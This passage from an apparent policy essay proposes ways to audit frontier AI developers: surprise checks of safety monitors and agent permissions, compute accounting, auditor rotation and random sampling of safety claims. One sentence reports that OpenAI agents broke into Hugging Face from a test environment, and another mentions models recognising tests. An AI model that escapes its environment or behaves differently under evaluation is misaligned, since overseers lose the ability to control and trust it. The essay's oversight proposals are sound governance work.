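An audit contract could fill this gap by listing what staff may tell the auditor and giving them a secure channel for it. If the company thought an employee had disclosed more than the contract allows, an outside arbitrator could hear the case before the company could dismiss the employee. The auditor should also choose some interviewees at random. If it draws 40 names from the staff list, nobody can assume that an employee who spends an hour with the auditor is a critic of the company.

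### What an unannounced check would inspect

Brundage and colleagues include unannounced inspections only at level 4. Some simple inspections would be possible much sooner, because they require permission more than new technology.

The auditor can test the public model from outside, so it should use a surprise visit to check which unreleased models are running, who is using them and what those models are allowed to do. It should also check who has recently copied model weights, whether the safety monitors are switched on, and what staff did about the latest alerts. A developer can switch a monitor back on or restrict an agent's permissions within minutes, so the auditor needs to see the live settings before anyone knows what it is looking for. The developer could still edit old logs before a visit. To prevent this, it could send the auditor a hash of its logs every day, as in the design for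 diagnostic software.

Computing records are harder to alter before an audit, so an auditor can check them at an announced visit. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its records show 66 million chip-hours of training, research and customer use, and 3 million of repairs and idle time. The missing 3 million chip-hours would keep about 4,200 chips busy all month, perhaps on a model the developer has not disclosed to the auditor. This is the same kind of check as comparing PIP's gel purchases with its output. It would miss actions that take almost no computing, such as turning off a filter or copying the weights onto a USB stick.

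Security limits how little notice auditors can give. If a developer had to admit strangers to its most sensitive systems at an hour's notice, a spy could pose as an auditor. The developer can instead vet a pool of auditors in advance and give them secure devices that work only on its premises. The auditors then choose the day and the questions, while the developer controls how information leaves the building. The developer should not ask for a new security clearance before each visit, because that would reveal that an audit was coming.

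Continuous monitoring is better than visits for settings that change daily, because software can alert the auditor within hours when someone disables a filter. But monitoring covers only the systems that the company has connected to it. Auditors who visit on random dates can check whether the company has other systems.

Another option is to place auditors inside the company permanently, as American regulators do at nuclear plants and the largest banks, so that the company has no visit to prepare for. But auditors who work beside the same engineers for years may grow as close to them as TÜV Rheinland's auditors did to PIP, so regular rotation is especially important for resident auditors.

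None of these safeguards works if the developer can refuse it without consequence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat an unjustified refusal as evidence against the developer. The contract should also let the auditor make any refusal public, since otherwise the only people who learn of it may be those who decided to refuse.

### Changing the auditor or the way it is chosen

The proposal sets no limit on how long an auditor may serve, and at level 3 the lead auditor stays for several years. Research on financial auditing has not settled whether changing firms improves audits. Changing firms has greater drawbacks in frontier AI because auditors are scarce and the systems are unfamiliar. If a new firm needs three months to understand a developer, that takes up 5 per cent of a five-year term, compared with 12.5 per cent of a two-year term. The developer might release a major model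 during that time.

| Change | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| New lead person, same firm | A fresh judgement and fewer personal ties | A handover of a few weeks |
| New firm | A rival reviews the old firm's work | Months of lost knowledge, and more people who know the developer's secrets |
| An outside body assigns the firm | The developer can't shop for a lenient auditor | Someone has to keep track of who is qualified and has no conflict of interest |

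Changing the lead auditor is easy enough to do every three years or so. But in an organisation of 20 or 50 people, the old and new leads probably know each other well, and both want to keep access to the developer's next model. Bringing in a lead from another organisation while the technical staff stay would make the audit more independent and keep most of the team's knowledge.

Developers should not be forced to change audit firms until several firms can carry out a whole audit. At present, one candidate might know only biology, another might advise a rival, and a third might employ too many of the developer's former staff. Limits on income from a single client may also be hard to meet. Under the 10 per cent limit common in other fields, an audit firm needs at least ten clients, and there may not be ten frontier developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need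 a higher limit, or that audit firms may need other kinds of work.

The most direct way to counter a developer's power over access is to have someone else assign the auditor. A regulator could keep a list of qualified lead auditors, remove those with a conflict of interest and choose one at random for a three-year term. The lead auditor would hire specialists in biology, cybersecurity and other fields. The developer could object to an auditor over a conflict of interest but could not choose the replacement.

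In Gujarat, random assignment of auditors was combined with central payment and back-checks, so random assignment alone may achieve less. It would achieve almost nothing if the developer could still decide what the assigned auditor saw, so lawmakers would also have to give the auditor a right of access.

### Drawing safety claims by lot

An auditor can't verify everything in a developer's safety report. If it checks the same claims each time, the developer can prepare those carefully and neglect the rest. The auditor can prevent this by choosing which claims to check at random after the developer has submitted the report.

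Suppose a report makes 200 claims, 20 of them false, and the auditor investigates 20 chosen at random. The auditor has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one false claim. If only two claims are false, the chance falls to 19 per cent. Random checks can therefore show whether a company is generally careless, but will probably miss a single important lie. The auditor should always verify the few claims on which the release depends and choose the others to check at random.

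To verify a claim that a model can't help a beginner make a toxin, for example, the auditor would repeat the company's test on the same version of the model. The auditor would also read a random sample of the answers, check how the company graded them, and find out whether the company ran the test several times and reported only the most reassuring result. Repeating a test does not correct flaws in its design, so a model that recognised it was being tested the first time may do so again.

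The code of practice already requires something similar on a small scale. For each relevant evaluation, developers must give the AI Office at least five random samples of what the testers asked and how the model responded. Five samples show what a test looks like but provide little evidence of its quality. If the developer graded one answer in ten wrongly, five samples would have only a 41 per cent chance of including a mistake, and it would take 29 to raise that chance to 95 per cent. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it should draw them itself from a complete numbered list.

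Random sample testing only works if developers make claims that could turn out to be false, such as "no employee can copy the weights alone" rather than "we take security seriously". A developer also decides what goes into its report, so sampling the report won't reveal incidents the developer left out. The auditor should also sample records that the company keeps for its own use, such as incident tickets and lists of computing jobs.

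### A second panel before major releases

A panel of independent experts could review the auditor's conclusions before a major release, as EU panels review some notified bodies' assessments of implants. A biologist might notice that a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons left out the step amateurs find hardest.

OpenAI tried something close to expert scrutiny before it released its downloadable gpt-oss models in 2025. Outside reviewers read drafts of its risk assessment and recommended changes. However, OpenAI requested the reviews itself, and a company that expects criticism can choose not to request one.

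The main difficulty with expert panels is speed. The EU's expert panels on medical devices have up to 60 days to give an opinion, which is longer than most outside assessors get to test an AI model. An AI panel could start by reviewing the auditor's draft report and give its opinion within ten business days of the final version. It would review only releases that raise a new kind of risk, such as the first model to cross one of the company's own danger thresholds, plus a small random sample of other releases to check whether this criterion missed any that needed review.

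"Release" would have to include a model's first wide use inside the company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, so a review only before public launch would have come too late.

Under the code of practice, a developer must already tell the AI Office whether and how outside evaluators influenced its decision to go ahead. It could also report how a panel's advice influenced that decision and publish its reasons for rejecting any of the advice. The case for a veto is strongest when a company plans to publish a model's weights, because it can never recall the copies that people download, whereas it can still restrict a model that it keeps on its own servers.

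Panel members and auditors would come from the same small field, and many would know one another. Including specialists from outside AI, such as biologists and bank security experts, would reduce this problem.

### Cost, leaks and false assurance

A large developer can easily afford $1 million for an audit, but a small one may not be able to, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some start-ups might give up on launching a product. For the largest companies, the main constraint is the shortage of auditors. If ten developers each needed 15 auditors all year, they would occupy 150 people, a large part of the field at the start of 2026. If governments made deep audits compulsory before training more auditors, the audits would probably be shallow. It makes more sense to begin with the few most advanced developers and to recruit university researchers, who already have many of the necessary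 skills.

Developers also worry about leaks, since every auditor with access is another person whom a spy could bribe or hack. An auditor that works for several rivals might carry ideas from one to another. A developer can reduce these risks by dividing sensitive information among several auditors and keeping it on its own premises. Engineers have built secure hardware that lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights and hides the test from the developer, but they have tried it only on small models. The danger of leaks is a good reason to restrict access to the weights, but not to stop a vetted auditor from reading an incident log or checking that a safety monitor is on.

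False assurance is a harder problem. TÜV Rheinland's certificates made PIP look safer than it was, and a favourable AI audit could do the same for a developer. Brundage and colleagues propose that each report state its scope and assurance level, and that the result be downgraded automatically when the company makes a significant change. This would help careful readers, but customers may notice only that the company passed.

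A second team could test how reliable a passing result is by repeating a random part of each audit with the same access. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If two competent teams often disagreed about the same developer, customers and governments would know not to rely on either team's verdict alone.
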